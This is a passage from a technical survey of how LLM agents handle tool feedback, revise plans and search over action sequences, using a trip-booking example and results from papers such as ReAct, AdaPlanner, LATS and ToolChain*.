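$$z_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t, z_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = (h_t, z_t, a_t, o_t).$$

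A thought doesn't change the environment, and no tool responds to it. It only adds text that the model reads when it chooses this action and later ones. Here is the loop in case A, where the first hotel is full:

| Round | Reason | Act | Observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need room prices before I book. | `check_rooms("Tuesday")` | Station Hotel 140, Park Hotel 170 |
| 2 | 120 + 140 = 260, which fits the budget. | `book_train("Tuesday")` | Booked, number T41 |
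| 3 | The Station Hotel is cheaper. | `book_hotel("Station")` | Error: no rooms left |
| 4 | The Park Hotel makes it 120 + 170 = 290, still under 300. | `book_hotel("Park")` | Booked, number H88 |
| 5 | Both bookings are done. | `send_email("T41", "H88")` | Sent |

In round 4 the model combines the error with a price from round 1 and checks the total. The loop lets the model do this sum but doesn't require it.

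### ReAct and Inner Monologue

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) got this behavior from PaLM-540B, a Google language model, without further training. They put one to six worked examples in the prompt, with thoughts that people had written. To measure what the thoughts contributed, they also prompted the model with the same examples with the thoughts removed.

| Test | Task | Without thoughts | ReAct |
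|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Answer questions from several articles | 25.7% | 27.4% |
| FEVER | Check claims against Wikipedia | 58.9% | 60.9% |
| ALFWorld | Find and use objects in a simulated home | 45% | 71% |
| WebShop | Buy a suitable product in a simulated shop | 30.1% | 40.0% |

The thoughts helped much more on the two tests with long sequences of actions. The ALFWorld figures are for the best of six prompts, and ReAct averaged 57% across all six. On HotpotQA, the model did slightly better (29.4%) when it reasoned without any tools.

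These results are weak evidence that the loop itself helps. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's success on tasks such as ALFWorld to how closely the worked examples resemble the test problems. It finds that small changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, could lower performance.

A few months before ReAct, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022) applied a similar method to robots in *Inner Monologue*. A language model chose the robot's next skill, such as picking up a block. After each skill, other software added a line of text to the prompt reporting whether the skill had worked or which objects were in view. On two tabletop tasks, a robot arm that looked at the scene only once, at the start, succeeded in 20% of runs. With both kinds of feedback, it succeeded in 90%, though each task had only ten runs.

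In an office kitchen, feedback raised a robot's success rate from 31% to 60% over 120 trials. Much of the difference came from trials in which people deliberately made a skill fail. Without feedback, the robot almost never completed those tasks, because it received no signal to try again.

### Reasoning between calls as a trained skill

In ReAct's main tests, the loop came from the prompt and the harness. But Yao and colleagues also trained smaller versions of PaLM on 3,000 trajectories in which ReAct had reached the right answer. On HotpotQA, the smallest of these did better than a model almost eight times its size that was only prompted. According to Hu and colleagues, developers first trained models on examples of tool use, and then turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts whole tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. This can teach a model when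 to call a tool and what to do after a bad result, without an example in the prompt.

Developer documentation has changed accordingly. Anthropic once offered a separate "think" tool, which let Claude pause in a long chain of calls and consider whether it had the information it needed. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* states that gpt-5.5 and gpt-5.4 can themselves think between tool calls. Developers can't turn thinking off in some of the newest models. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, these include Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, although they may still skip thinking on an easy request. OpenAI likewise rejects requests to GPT-6.2 Astra that set the reasoning effort to "none".

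Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* compares two runs of a task in which a user asks for the revenue from 150 units at $50 each and how it compares with the monthly average. In both runs the model calls a calculator, which returns 7,500, and then a database, which returns 5,200. In one run the model thinks only at the start, while in the other it also thinks after each result and works out that 7,500 is 44% above average before it answers. Both runs allow step modification, since the model reads each result before its next call. Thinking between calls also gives the model a chance to interpret the result.

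The harness has to return the model's earlier thinking along with each result. In *Extended thinking with tool use*, Albert (2025) warns that if a developer leaves the thinking out, Claude continues the task without the reasoning it did before the call.

Claude's reasoning is harder to oversee than ReAct's. ReAct's thoughts were ordinary text, and Yao and colleagues could redirect an agent mid-run by editing one. Anthropic never returns Claude's raw reasoning. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but most newer Claude models omit even that by default.

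### The value of noticing errors

An open-loop plan with ten necessary steps, each 95% reliable, succeeds about 60% of the time if failures are independent. An agent that reads each result has a chance to do better. Suppose that it notices a failed step with probability $d$ and, once it has noticed, repairs it with probability $r$. A step then ends well if it works at once, or if it fails and the agent both notices and repairs it:

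$$q = p + (1-p)\,d\,r.$$

With $p = 0.95$, $d = 0.8$ and $r = 0.7$, this gives $q = 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.56 = 0.978$. Ten steps now succeed with probability $0.978^{10} \approx 0.80$.

The gain is larger on longer tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the length at which a chain's chance of success drops to $s$ as $\ln(s)/\ln(p)$, rounded up. For $s = 0.5$ and $p = 0.95$, this is 14 steps. The formula assumes that the model never corrects itself, but replacing $p$ with $q$ allows for repairs and raises the length to 32 steps.

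Real agents vary widely in how many errors they repair. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) checked whether agents fixed each of 1,403 errors in 1,259 trajectories without outside help. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports a similar measurement for a small model, Qwen3-8B. Both papers measure the product $dr$, so their results can be used directly in the formula. The last column assumes that 95% of steps succeed on the first attempt, a figure that was not measured for these agents.

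| Agent | Errors repaired ($dr$) | Ten-step success at $p = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B on two tool-use tests | 18.7% | 66% |
| GPT-5 on websites | 32.8% | 71% |
| Three larger models on desktop tasks | 54.8% | 80% |

On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 46% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 66%. The median repair took two steps on the desktop and three on the web, but the longest took 78.

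Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they repaired every error. They completed 18% of the tasks in which they repaired only some errors, and 21% of those in which they repaired none. This fits the assumption that a single unrepaired error is often enough to make a task fail, although the tasks with full repair may also have been easier.

The formula leaves out false alarms. At $p = 0.95$, there are 19 correct steps for every failed one, so an agent that spoils 3% of its correct steps by trying to fix them loses everything it gains from real repairs.

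### Errors that the results don't reveal

The value of $d$ depends heavily on what the tools return. In case A, the hotel replies that it has no rooms, which a model can hardly miss. But suppose the model misreads "early next week" and books a train for the wrong Tuesday. The railway site returns a normal confirmation, and no result contradicts the mistake, so $d$ is close to zero and skill at repairing errors doesn't help. With $d = 0.2$ and the other values unchanged, ten steps succeed 64% of the time, hardly better than with no feedback.

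Such errors are common in at least one test. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) used an environment in which an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues. In 393 of the 1,074 runs in which the agent declared the task finished, the grid contained a wrong value that a tool had confirmed as set. The confirmation was accurate, but it meant only that the tool had stored the value.

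Confirmations can also be false. In a second experiment, gpt-5.5 and claude-sonnet-5 took over half-finished tasks in simulated everyday apps, where the last change to the database hadn't taken effect. The models completed 28% of the tasks when the history contained a success message for that change, compared with 45% when it contained a failure message. Similarly, the robot in Inner Monologue moved on from an unfinished step when its software wrongly reported success, and repeated finished work when the software wrongly reported failure.

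Other errors show up late. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the first error in 1,794 trajectories of coding agents typically came early, but its symptoms appeared only much later. By then, many actions may depend on it. A developer can raise $d$ by adding calls that only check for errors, such as one that reads the date on the train ticket. The agent then has to compare that date with the user's request, because the date will match the agent's own earlier misreading.

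The chance of repair, $r$, also varies with the kind of error. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) separates errors that the agent can't fix, such as a refused permission, from ambiguous ones, such as a missing file. After a refusal, the agent should stop and tell the user. After a missing-file error, it might need to try another path, run another command or report the problem. Both kinds of error reach the model as text in its history, and the model has to work out which kind it has received.

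### Sensible steps and repeated calls

An agent can also go wrong when every result is accurate. In case B, an agent that thinks only about the next booking may pay for the Tuesday train, even though the room price that rules out Tuesday is already in its history.

Yao and colleagues found some evidence that reacting to feedback isn't enough. When they limited the thoughts in their ALFWorld prompts to the state of the room and the current subgoal, modelled on Inner Monologue, success fell from 71% to 53%. The agents often misjudged whether a subgoal was finished or what should come next, because they hadn't broken down the overall goal. A thought that covers the whole remaining trip would prevent the mistake in case B, but a model that writes such a thought is already doing much of what plan revision involves.

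An agent can also get stuck on one call. Yao and colleagues often saw ReAct repeat its previous thoughts and actions, and suspected this was partly because they always took the model's most likely next token. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines small models that repeat a call just after being shown that it failed. This likely happens in part because language models become more likely to write a sentence the more often it appears in the text. The failed call is part of that text, so each repetition makes another more likely.

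Deleting the failed call from the history would break this cycle, but it would also delete the error message that explains what went wrong. *Feedback That Backfires* instead keeps the message and prevents the model from writing exactly the same call again. In general use, this rule would also block useful retries, since repeating the call is the right response to a brief network fault. It also wouldn't stop an agent that changes one character each time.

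### Earlier mistakes in the history

A model's mistakes can make further mistakes more likely even when it isn't repeating a call. Sinha and colleagues isolated this effect with a task that requires no planning. They gave the model a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received one word, added its number to a running total, and replied with only the new total.

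Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best in this first experiment, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns more than half the time. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a reply as correct if the model had added the right number to its previous total, so an old error didn't automatically make later replies wrong.

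The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models handled long histories better, but they were no better at handling histories with errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model were nearly perfect after a correct history but still got worse as the share of errors rose. A plausible explanation is that a language model learns to produce likely continuations of a text, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. In the chain calculation, $p$ can therefore fall during a run.

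Thinking removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that these models didn't refer back to their earlier answers while thinking. This does no harm when adding up numbers, because each turn needs only the latest total and the next number, but an agent booking a trip has to rely on its earlier actions.

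Later tests suggest that thinking doesn't fully prevent earlier errors from misleading models. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave 11 reasoning models failed attempts at problems in maths, science, code and puzzles. The models then tended to make structurally similar errors, even when the attempt was labelled as wrong. The effect was weaker in the strongest models but still present. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that earlier wrong answers could mislead models even on problems where they had started out confident.

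These two tests, like the running total, involve no environment. In an environment, a mistake may have left effects that the agent needs to know about. Pakhomov and colleagues tested this by pausing agents after they had entered a wrong value in the grid. The researchers then edited the history in different ways, without changing the grid, and let gpt-5.5 or claude-sonnet-5 continue. The score was the share of the next few unfinished or wrong entries that the model got right.

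| What the history contained | Entries right |
|---|---|
| The error and a note with no useful information | 51% |
| The error and a truthful note giving the correct value | 66% |
| The error, unedited | 50% |
| A false record that the agent had entered the correct value | 44% |

The model did worse with the false record than with the error left in place, even though the false record contained the right answer and no visible mistake. The model may have taken the record to mean that this part of the work was finished. A harness that shortens or tidies an agent's history can create the same problem. If it replaces the failed hotel booking in case A with a line about a room at the Station Hotel, the agent has no reason to try the Park Hotel.

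## Rewriting the remaining plan

Having to rewrite the rest of the plan can stop an agent from buying the Tuesday train ticket in case B of the trip. How well this works depends on the trigger (the event that makes the agent revise) and on how much of the old plan the new one keeps.

### Plans with built-in checks

AdaPlanner, the 2023 system from Sun and colleagues, writes its plan as a Python function. The function divides the task into sub-goals, and each sub-goal ends with an assertion, a line of code that stops the program unless a stated condition is true. A plan for the trip in this style could begin like this:

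```python
def solution(agent, start_from=1):
    if start_from <= 1:    # Sub-goal 1: find an affordable room
        room = agent.check_rooms("Tuesday")
        assert room.price + 120 <= 300, agent.report()
    if start_from <= 2:    # Sub-goal 2: book the train
        train = agent.book_train("Tuesday")
        assert train.confirmed, agent.report()
    ...
```

An assertion specifies only what must be true, so the model doesn't have to work out in advance what to do if it's false, as it would when writing the branches of an if-else script. If the room costs 190, the assertion fails, the program stops, and the model decides what to do next.

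AdaPlanner runs a plan in these steps:

1. The model writes the plan and corrects any syntax errors.
2. The program carries out the actions for one sub-goal.
3. If a result is of the expected kind but a later action needs a detail from it, the plan calls a function named `ask_LLM()` to extract it. Sun and colleagues call this in-plan refinement.
4. At the end of the sub-goal, the program tests the assertion. If the condition is true, the next sub-goal begins.
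5. If it's false, the model receives a report of the current situation and rewrites the plan. This is out-of-plan refinement.
6. The model compares the old plan with the new one and sets `start_from`, the point where the new plan takes over. The program keeps the variables it had saved, so the agent doesn't repeat finished work.

In one of the paper's examples from ALFWorld, the simulated home, the task is to put clean lettuce on the dining table. The agent reads that a countertop holds a knife, a lettuce, a saltshaker and a soap bottle, and `ask_LLM()` picks out the name of the lettuce. Later the agent tries to clean the lettuce but fails because the agent isn't at a sink. The report gives the agent's location, the object it is holding and its last three exchanges with the environment. The model adds a move to the sink and resumes from step 3, without searching for the lettuce again.

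On 134 ALFWorld tasks, AdaPlanner succeeded 91.8% of the time with a GPT-3 model, compared with 61.9% for ReAct. With GPT-3.5, AdaPlanner succeeded 80.6% of the time and ReAct 47.8%. MiniWoB++ is a set of small web tasks that involve clicking and typing. On nine of these tasks, where the page changes in response to the agent, AdaPlanner scored 91.1%, compared with 81.6% for RCI, a method that changes only the current action. On 44 tasks without such feedback, AdaPlanner scored 93.2% and RCI 92.7%.

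This pattern suggests that AdaPlanner made good use of feedback, and its success rate on ALFWorld also rose with each round of revision. But it also depended heavily on writing the plan as code. When Sun and colleagues replaced the code with ordinary language, the success rate fell from 81% to 46%, slightly below ReAct with the same model. AdaPlanner's lead over ReAct is therefore weak evidence that revising the plan helps by itself. Newer models may need the code format less.

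*Describe, Explain, Plan and Select* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) introduces DEPS, a Minecraft agent that revises its plan whenever a sub-goal fails. A program describes the situation in text, and the language model explains what was wrong with the plan (for example, that it needed a stone pickaxe) and then writes a new one. If several sub-goals are possible, a separately trained network picks the one it predicts will take the least time. On 71 tasks, DEPS nearly doubled the overall success rate of earlier language-model planners.

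### What each trigger misses

An assertion is one of several possible triggers. The table compares it with three others.

| Trigger | When the agent revises | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | After each result | Problems that the model doesn't recognize in the result |
| Tool error | After a call fails | Bad news or wrong data that arrives without an error |
| Failed assertion | When a stated condition is false | Problems that no assertion covers |
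| Schedule | After a fixed number of actions | Problems that do their damage before the next revision |

In case B, the price check returns 190 without an error. An agent that revises only after errors therefore buys the Tuesday train and discovers the problem when the hotel rejects a booking at 140, which leaves it in case C. An agent that revises after every two actions is also too late, because the train is the second action. The assertion in the sample plan stops the agent in time, but only because it tests the budget before the train booking. An assertion that tested only whether the hotel had a room would have passed.

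A tool that returns a plausible wrong answer is harder to catch. If the hotel site shows last month's price of 140, no error occurs, and the budget assertion passes because it tests the same wrong number. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents built on nine models recovered when chosen simulated tools failed, either with an error message or with a well-formed but wrong result, such as a negative number of items in stock. Some faults affected only the first call and others were permanent. An agent counted as recovered if it retried successfully, found another route, or stopped when no route existed.

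| What the tool returned | Recovery from a fault on the first call only | Recovery from a permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81% | 38% |
| Wrong result | 28% | 18% |

These averages come from runs in which the prompt warned that tools might fail. The agents could react to every result, so revising the plan at every step wouldn't have solved the problem by itself, because the model also has to doubt the result. The warning helped with this. When a tool returned a wrong result once, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 7% of the tasks without the warning and 43% with it. It completed about 70% when all the tools worked.

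A developer can add an assertion that compares important values from two independent sources. This catches an outdated price if the second source is up to date, but it requires another call.

More frequent revision gives the agent more chances to notice a problem, but also more chances to spoil a good plan. Wang, Karnik and colleagues (2025), in *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications*, tested this with a simulated robot arm that sorted objects. They combined four tasks with three models that can read images, and ran each of the 12 combinations 50 times. All the planners revised after a failed action, and some also revised on a schedule. The planner that revised every two actions had the best completion rate in 10 of the 12 combinations, but the difference was statistically significant in only two. Nothing in these scenes moved unless the robot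 moved it, so frequent revision added little new information. It would probably help more where prices or websites change during the task.

A more selective trigger can avoid many revisions. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) compares triggers for an agent that works with a partner in a game. In one setting, an agent that revised its plan only when the partner's behavior contradicted its assumptions about the partner made 2 revisions per game. Revising every ten steps led to 43 revisions, asking a second language model when to revise led to 119, and reacting to certain events, such as the partner finishing a job, led to 169. The rewards were similar, at 1,533 for the selective trigger and between 1,480 and 1,510 for the others. Some of the other triggers led to higher rewards in other settings, but none did so consistently.

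### Whole plans against single steps

Most early comparisons between planning ahead and acting step by step gave the planner no way to revise its plan. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by using a planner that writes a whole plan and rewrites the rest of it only when a tool call fails. The other agent chooses one call at a time, as ReAct does.

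Their argument begins with what the model reads in each design. Suppose that the call at step $k$ fails. The step-by-step agent chooses its next action from the history so far, and the planning agent writes all its remaining actions from the same history:

$$a_{k+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_{k+1}), \qquad (a_{k+1}, \dots, a_{T'}) \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_{k+1}).$$

The two agents therefore have the same information after a failure, but the step-by-step agent reads the history before every call and the planning agent reads it only when the trigger fires. In a ten-step task with one failed call, the step-by-step agent runs the model about eleven times and the planning agent runs it twice. Otani and colleagues predicted that a planning agent with a suitable trigger would be about as accurate as the step-by-step agent and use much less compute.

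The researchers tested this on five datasets. In four of them (KQA Pro, GrailQA, WebQSP and GraphQ), an agent answers questions by querying a structured database. The fifth combines up to five HotpotQA questions into one task, which the agent answers by searching Wikipedia. Both agents had the same tools and worked examples, and their instructions differed only in whether to write the entire plan or one action. They ran each configuration three times.

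The table shows how many percentage points the step-by-step agent gained or lost relative to the planning agent. The last column shows the ratio of the step-by-step agent's input tokens to the planning agent's, as a range across the four models.

| Dataset | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B | Gemini-3-Flash | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro | +0.2 | +1.1 | +1.4 | −3.8 | 2.7–4.7 times |
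| GrailQA | +0.1 | −2.3 | +1.7 | −15.4 | 1.6–3.6 times |
| WebQSP | −2.2 | −1.2 | +0.4 | −1.6 | 3.1–3.7 times |
| GraphQ | +0.5 | −0.2 | −2.6 | −17.2 | 1.3–3.5 times |
| Combined HotpotQA | +3.2 | −1.2 | +9.8 | −2.6 | 1.4–1.9 times |

The two agents' accuracy was within four points in 17 of the 20 comparisons. Accuracy varied much more between datasets, from 80–91% on KQA Pro to 52–62% on the combined HotpotQA questions. The step-by-step agent always used more input tokens than the planning agent, as ReAct did in the comparison with ReWOO. The ratio of its input tokens to the planning agent's was highest on KQA Pro, where each call to the model includes descriptions of 27 tools, and fairly low on HotpotQA, which has two tools. The planning agent wrote more output tokens with every model except GPT-5-mini, though the numbers were small compared with the input.

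Otani and colleagues also tested two situations where frequent feedback might help. Longer and more branched tasks lowered accuracy for both agents, usually by similar amounts. They then made the tools harder to use. For example, a database query for "employees" would fail if the field was named "employee_counts", and the search tool used only its top document instead of the top ten. Both agents again lost similar amounts in most cases. The main exception was Gemini-3-Flash, which lost 19.0 points on HotpotQA when it worked step by step and 6.5 when it planned.

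Repeated calls explain part of this. On the combined HotpotQA questions, Gemini-3-Flash repeated a call with identical arguments in 45.5% of tasks when it worked step by step and in 5.9% when it planned. With the stricter search tool, these figures rose to 66.9% and 13.9%. In one task, the agent had to find out which film director, John Schlesinger or Barbara Albert, was also a writer and producer. The step-by-step agent searched for Schlesinger's occupations, reworded the query slightly after each failure, and then repeated a query exactly. The planning agent turned to Albert after a failure and later came back to Schlesinger with a more specific query. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to write a path to the final answer makes the model reconsider its strategy, while a model that writes only one call tends to retry.

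Results on the four database sets fit this explanation. When Gemini-3-Flash worked step by step, it repeated calls in 5.5% of WebQSP tasks, 10.0% of KQA Pro, 29.3% of GrailQA and 35.8% of GraphQ, and its performance fell further behind planning in the same order. If loops cause most of the gap, a developer might close much of it with a rule against identical calls instead of a new planner.

Qwen3 on HotpotQA is the clearest counterexample. It scored 61.5% when it worked step by step and 51.7% when it planned, a difference of 9.8 points. It repeated calls in only 0.4% of its step-by-step runs, so there were almost no loops for planning to prevent. GPT-4.1-mini, which also rarely repeated a call, scored 3.2 points higher step by step than with planning on the same questions. A developer should therefore test the particular model before choosing a design.

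Otani and colleagues point out that their results apply to well-defined questions about data, and they expect step-by-step work to keep an advantage in exploratory or highly uncertain tasks. Two features of their tests make late revision fairly safe. A failed call usually returns nothing, which a program can easily detect. The tools also only look things up, so an agent that discovers a problem three calls late has wasted some tokens but hasn't bought anything. Case B has neither feature, since the problem appears in a normal result and the next action costs 120.

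### Steps that the agent cannot know in advance

An agent on an unfamiliar website may not know which buttons exist until it opens the page. In other tasks, the agent discovers some requirements only when its plan violates them. The studies below test plan revision under such conditions, but none compares it with working step by step, so they can't show which is better.

Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, gave three small models 104 tasks on live websites. Each model first wrote a list of sub-goals, then tried to achieve them by clicking, typing and following links. After each sub-goal, a language model judged whether the agent had achieved it. If a sub-goal failed repeatedly, the agent could revise its plan once, either by continuing from the last success or by starting a new plan.

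With gpt-5-nano, the main model in the study, one revision clearly raised the shares of sub-goals and tasks completed. The revised plans were less like the plans people had written for the same tasks, with exact matches to human steps falling from 60.6% to 56.1% for plans in ordinary language and from 67.7% to 59.0% for plans in a formal planning language. That drop is reasonable, because the revised plans could take account of what the agent had found on the site. But some of the gain in completion may come from having a second attempt, since the comparison didn't give the unrevised plan an equal number of extra tries.

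Poor execution limited how much better plans could help these agents. Even with sub-goals written by people, gpt-5-nano completed only 36.4% of the tasks, because it often failed to turn a sensible sub-goal into the right clicks. About a third of its actions changed nothing on the page. Gemini 2.5 Flash was worse at carrying out sub-goals and gained little from revision. The judge that triggered revisions was also unreliable. When the researchers checked 50 of its decisions by hand, they agreed with 41. Errors at this rate will sometimes start a needless revision or let a failed sub-goal pass.

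In the robot experiments, a planner that revised after a failed action put all the objects in place more often than one that never revised, in all 12 combinations of task and model. The average improvement was 21.7%, and seven of the differences were statistically significant. But some tasks also had rules about the order in which the robot should move things, and revision didn't help the planner follow them. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the planner having only one chance to revise. It may also be because revision was triggered by failed actions. The software rejected a placement that would cause a collision, but a move in the wrong order could go through without an error.

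*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can keep revising its plan as new requirements are revealed. It gives each of 307 household tasks, such as removing wrinkles from a suit, a hidden list of constraints. Some concern the home (there is no iron) and others the user (who worries about tools that produce high heat). The medium setting has about 20 of each kind per task. The model proposes a plan, is told only which constraints that plan breaks, and tries again.

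GPT-5 solved 67.75% of tasks, the most of the ten models tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34.5%, although in 91% of tasks it reached a plan that broke no constraints. Many of these plans wouldn't have done the job well enough. On average, 18% of tasks ended early because the model proposed two plans in a row that broke only known constraints.

Forgetting explains only part of this. When the researchers listed all the known constraints before every new attempt, more plans satisfied them, but accuracy rose by less than 3 points for three of the four models they tested this way. They also gave the model specific criticism of a failed plan, for example that it wouldn't achieve the goal. Accuracy rose by about 10 points, but the share of plans that satisfied every constraint fell by about 20 points for two proprietary models and 40 points for two open ones. The models fixed the fault they were told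 about but broke constraints that the earlier plan had satisfied. A developer should therefore check a revised plan against every requirement, including those the old plan met.

### How much of the plan to change

A rewrite of all the remaining actions can leave some of them unchanged. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to revise a trip that a traveler has already accepted. In each of 500 cases, one flight, hotel or attraction became unavailable. A valid new trip existed in 375 cases, and in the other 125 the right response was to report that there was none. The table shows the results for a method that uses no language model and for two that use Gemini 3.8 Flash.

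| Method | Success | Changes per revised trip | Share of old trip kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| New plan from scratch, using a constraint solver | 97.0% | 6.6 | 65% |
| Structured repair, without a language model | 96.8% | 1.0 | 93% |
| Local edits by the language model | 87.8% | 1.0 | 93% |

The first two methods were equally successful, but planning from scratch also replaced several arrangements that still worked. The solver had not been told to stay close to the old trip, and a developer could avoid these extra changes by telling it to. Local edits can also fall short, as in case B, where replacing only the hotel can't bring the trip within budget. In a second set of 200 cases, planning from scratch with Gemini had the highest success rate when several parts of a trip failed at once.

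A simple remedy is to show the model its old plan, with a note of which actions worked. In the robot experiments, this improved task completion in 21 of 24 comparisons, by 28.2% on average. The model became less likely to break rules that the old plan had followed, but also less likely to fix the old plan's violations.

*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when each response is best. In the model, an agent should repair a plan when the damage is small, write a new one when it's large, and give up when even a new plan isn't worth the effort. The model also adds a penalty for each changed action, because other people may have relied on it. If writing a new plan takes no effort, this penalty is the only remaining reason to keep a worse old one. In the trip example, the penalty could include having to ask the user to approve the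 new day.

To estimate the damage, Tewari counts the actions that depend on the one that failed. For a plan with $n$ actions, if any one of them is equally likely to fail, the expected number that the agent has to recheck is

$$1 + \frac{R}{n},$$

where $R$ is the number of pairs in which one action depends on the other, directly or through steps in between. In the trip's dependency graph, the hotel booking depends on the price check, and the email depends on all three earlier actions. That makes $R = 4$, so the agent has to recheck two of the four actions on average. If each action depended on the one before it, $R$ would be 6 and the average would be 2.5. One failure therefore spreads further through a plan whose steps form a single chain.

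The dependency graph gives the wrong answer for case B, though. The hotel and train bookings share a date and a budget, but the graph doesn't include either constraint. It has no arrow from the hotel to the train, so an agent that rechecked only the dependent actions would move the hotel to Wednesday and leave the train on Tuesday.

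## Searching over alternative sequences of actions

An agent that revises its plan still has only one plan at a time. It could instead write several possible continuations, compare them, and carry out the best one. In case B of the trip, where no Tuesday room costs less than 190, comparing complete trips would show that Wednesday fits the budget and Tuesday doesn't. Most tasks have far too many possible sequences to compare, so a search method needs a rule for choosing which to examine.

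### A tree of actions

The alternatives form a tree. The root is the task, each branch adds one action, and each node stands for the sequence of actions that leads to it. Suppose the agent can choose between two rooms on each day:

```
Task
├── Tuesday train, 120
│   ├── room at 190: total 310
│   └── room at 210: total 330
└── Wednesday train, 110
    ├── room at 140: total 250
    └── room at 160: total 270
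```

With $b$ possible actions at each of $T$ steps, there are $b^T$ sequences. The trip-booking test that Zhuang and colleagues used has 20 functions, so five calls allow 20⁵ = 3.2 million sequences, before counting different arguments. A language model greatly shrinks the search tree by proposing only a few plausible actions at each node, but the search cannot find an action that the model never proposes.

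Depth-first search follows one branch to its end. If the branch fails, the search returns to the most recent action with an untried alternative. In the tree above, it tries both Tuesday rooms before it tries Wednesday. This is quick when the early guesses are good, but exploring the branches below a bad first choice can take up most of the search.

Breadth-first search extends every branch by one action before it extends any branch by two, so it considers both trains and then all four rooms. The number of branches grows quickly, so versions for language models often keep only the most promising few at each level.

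Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) works in rounds. Each round follows a path down the tree, adds new actions at the end of it, continues from one of them to a complete plan, and uses that plan's score to update the average of every action on the path. To decide which way to go at each node, it picks the action $n$ with the highest value of

$$V(n) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(p)}{N(n)}},$$

where $V(n)$ is the action's average score so far, $N(n)$ is how often the search has tried it, $N(p)$ is how often the search has visited the node above it, and $w$ sets how much to favor rarely tried actions. Suppose that after ten rounds, Tuesday has an average of 0.5 from eight tries and Wednesday has 0.4 from two. With $w = 1$, Tuesday gets 0.5 + 0.54 = 1.04 and Wednesday gets 0.4 + 1.07 = 1.47. The next round tries Wednesday, because two tries are weak evidence that it's worse.

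A\* (pronounced "A star") adds the cost so far to an estimate of the remaining cost, and always extends the node with the lowest total. If the agent estimates that any room will cost 135, the total is 255 for Tuesday and 245 for Wednesday. A\* extends Wednesday first and finds the complete trip for 250. It can then stop without checking the Tuesday rooms, because the estimated cost of a Tuesday trip is at least 255.

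### Earlier search methods

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested breadth-first and depth-first search over steps of reasoning. One test was the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4 proposed possible next equations and rated whether each could still lead to 24, and the program kept the best five at each step. This solved 74% of 100 games, compared with 4% when GPT-4 reasoned through a single attempt. About 60% of the single attempts had already failed after the first equation.

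Much of this gain may come from making more attempts. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that generating about 150 direct answers per game and checking each with a reliable program solved 70% of the same games at a similar cost. Many tool-use tasks have no such checker.

RAP ("reasoning via planning"), described in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023), uses MCTS. The same language model proposes actions and predicts their effects, without contacting a real environment. On a block-stacking test, RAP succeeded in 64% of tasks with a model that almost always failed with step-by-step reasoning alone. *MASTER* (2025) questions whether RAP's scores are accurate, since RAP runs only one simulation to estimate each reward.

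*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) introduced LATS, which replaces these predictions with real observations by running each proposed action before scoring it. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection to use in later attempts. With GPT-3.5, LATS doubled ReAct's performance on HotpotQA. LATS assumes that an agent can return to an earlier step by restoring the earlier text, which works after a Wikipedia search but not after buying a train ticket.

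Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *ToolLLM*, applied depth-first search to more than 16,000 real online functions. The model could call a "give up" function to abandon a branch. The program then gave it the earlier attempts from that point and an instruction to try something different. They chose depth-first search because they needed only one working sequence per task, and breadth-first search would have required too many model calls.

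With ChatGPT, this method completed 63.8% of tasks, compared with 35.3% for ReAct. ReAct completed 44.5% when it was allowed to restart until it had used as much computation as the search, so extra attempts explain only part of the gain. The request for a different action may explain some of the rest, since a restarted agent can easily repeat its mistake. Failed branches are also useful for training. *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) pairs them with successful branches from the same tree as examples of worse and better choices.

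### How ToolChain\* works

ToolChain\* applies A\* to tool calls. Its cost is a score for how doubtful a sequence of calls looks, and has nothing to do with money. The search repeats three phases:

1. **Select.** Among the nodes that it hasn't extended yet, the program picks the one with the lowest cost $f(n)$.
2. **Expand.** The program samples ten next actions from the model and removes duplicates. Each distinct action becomes a new node.
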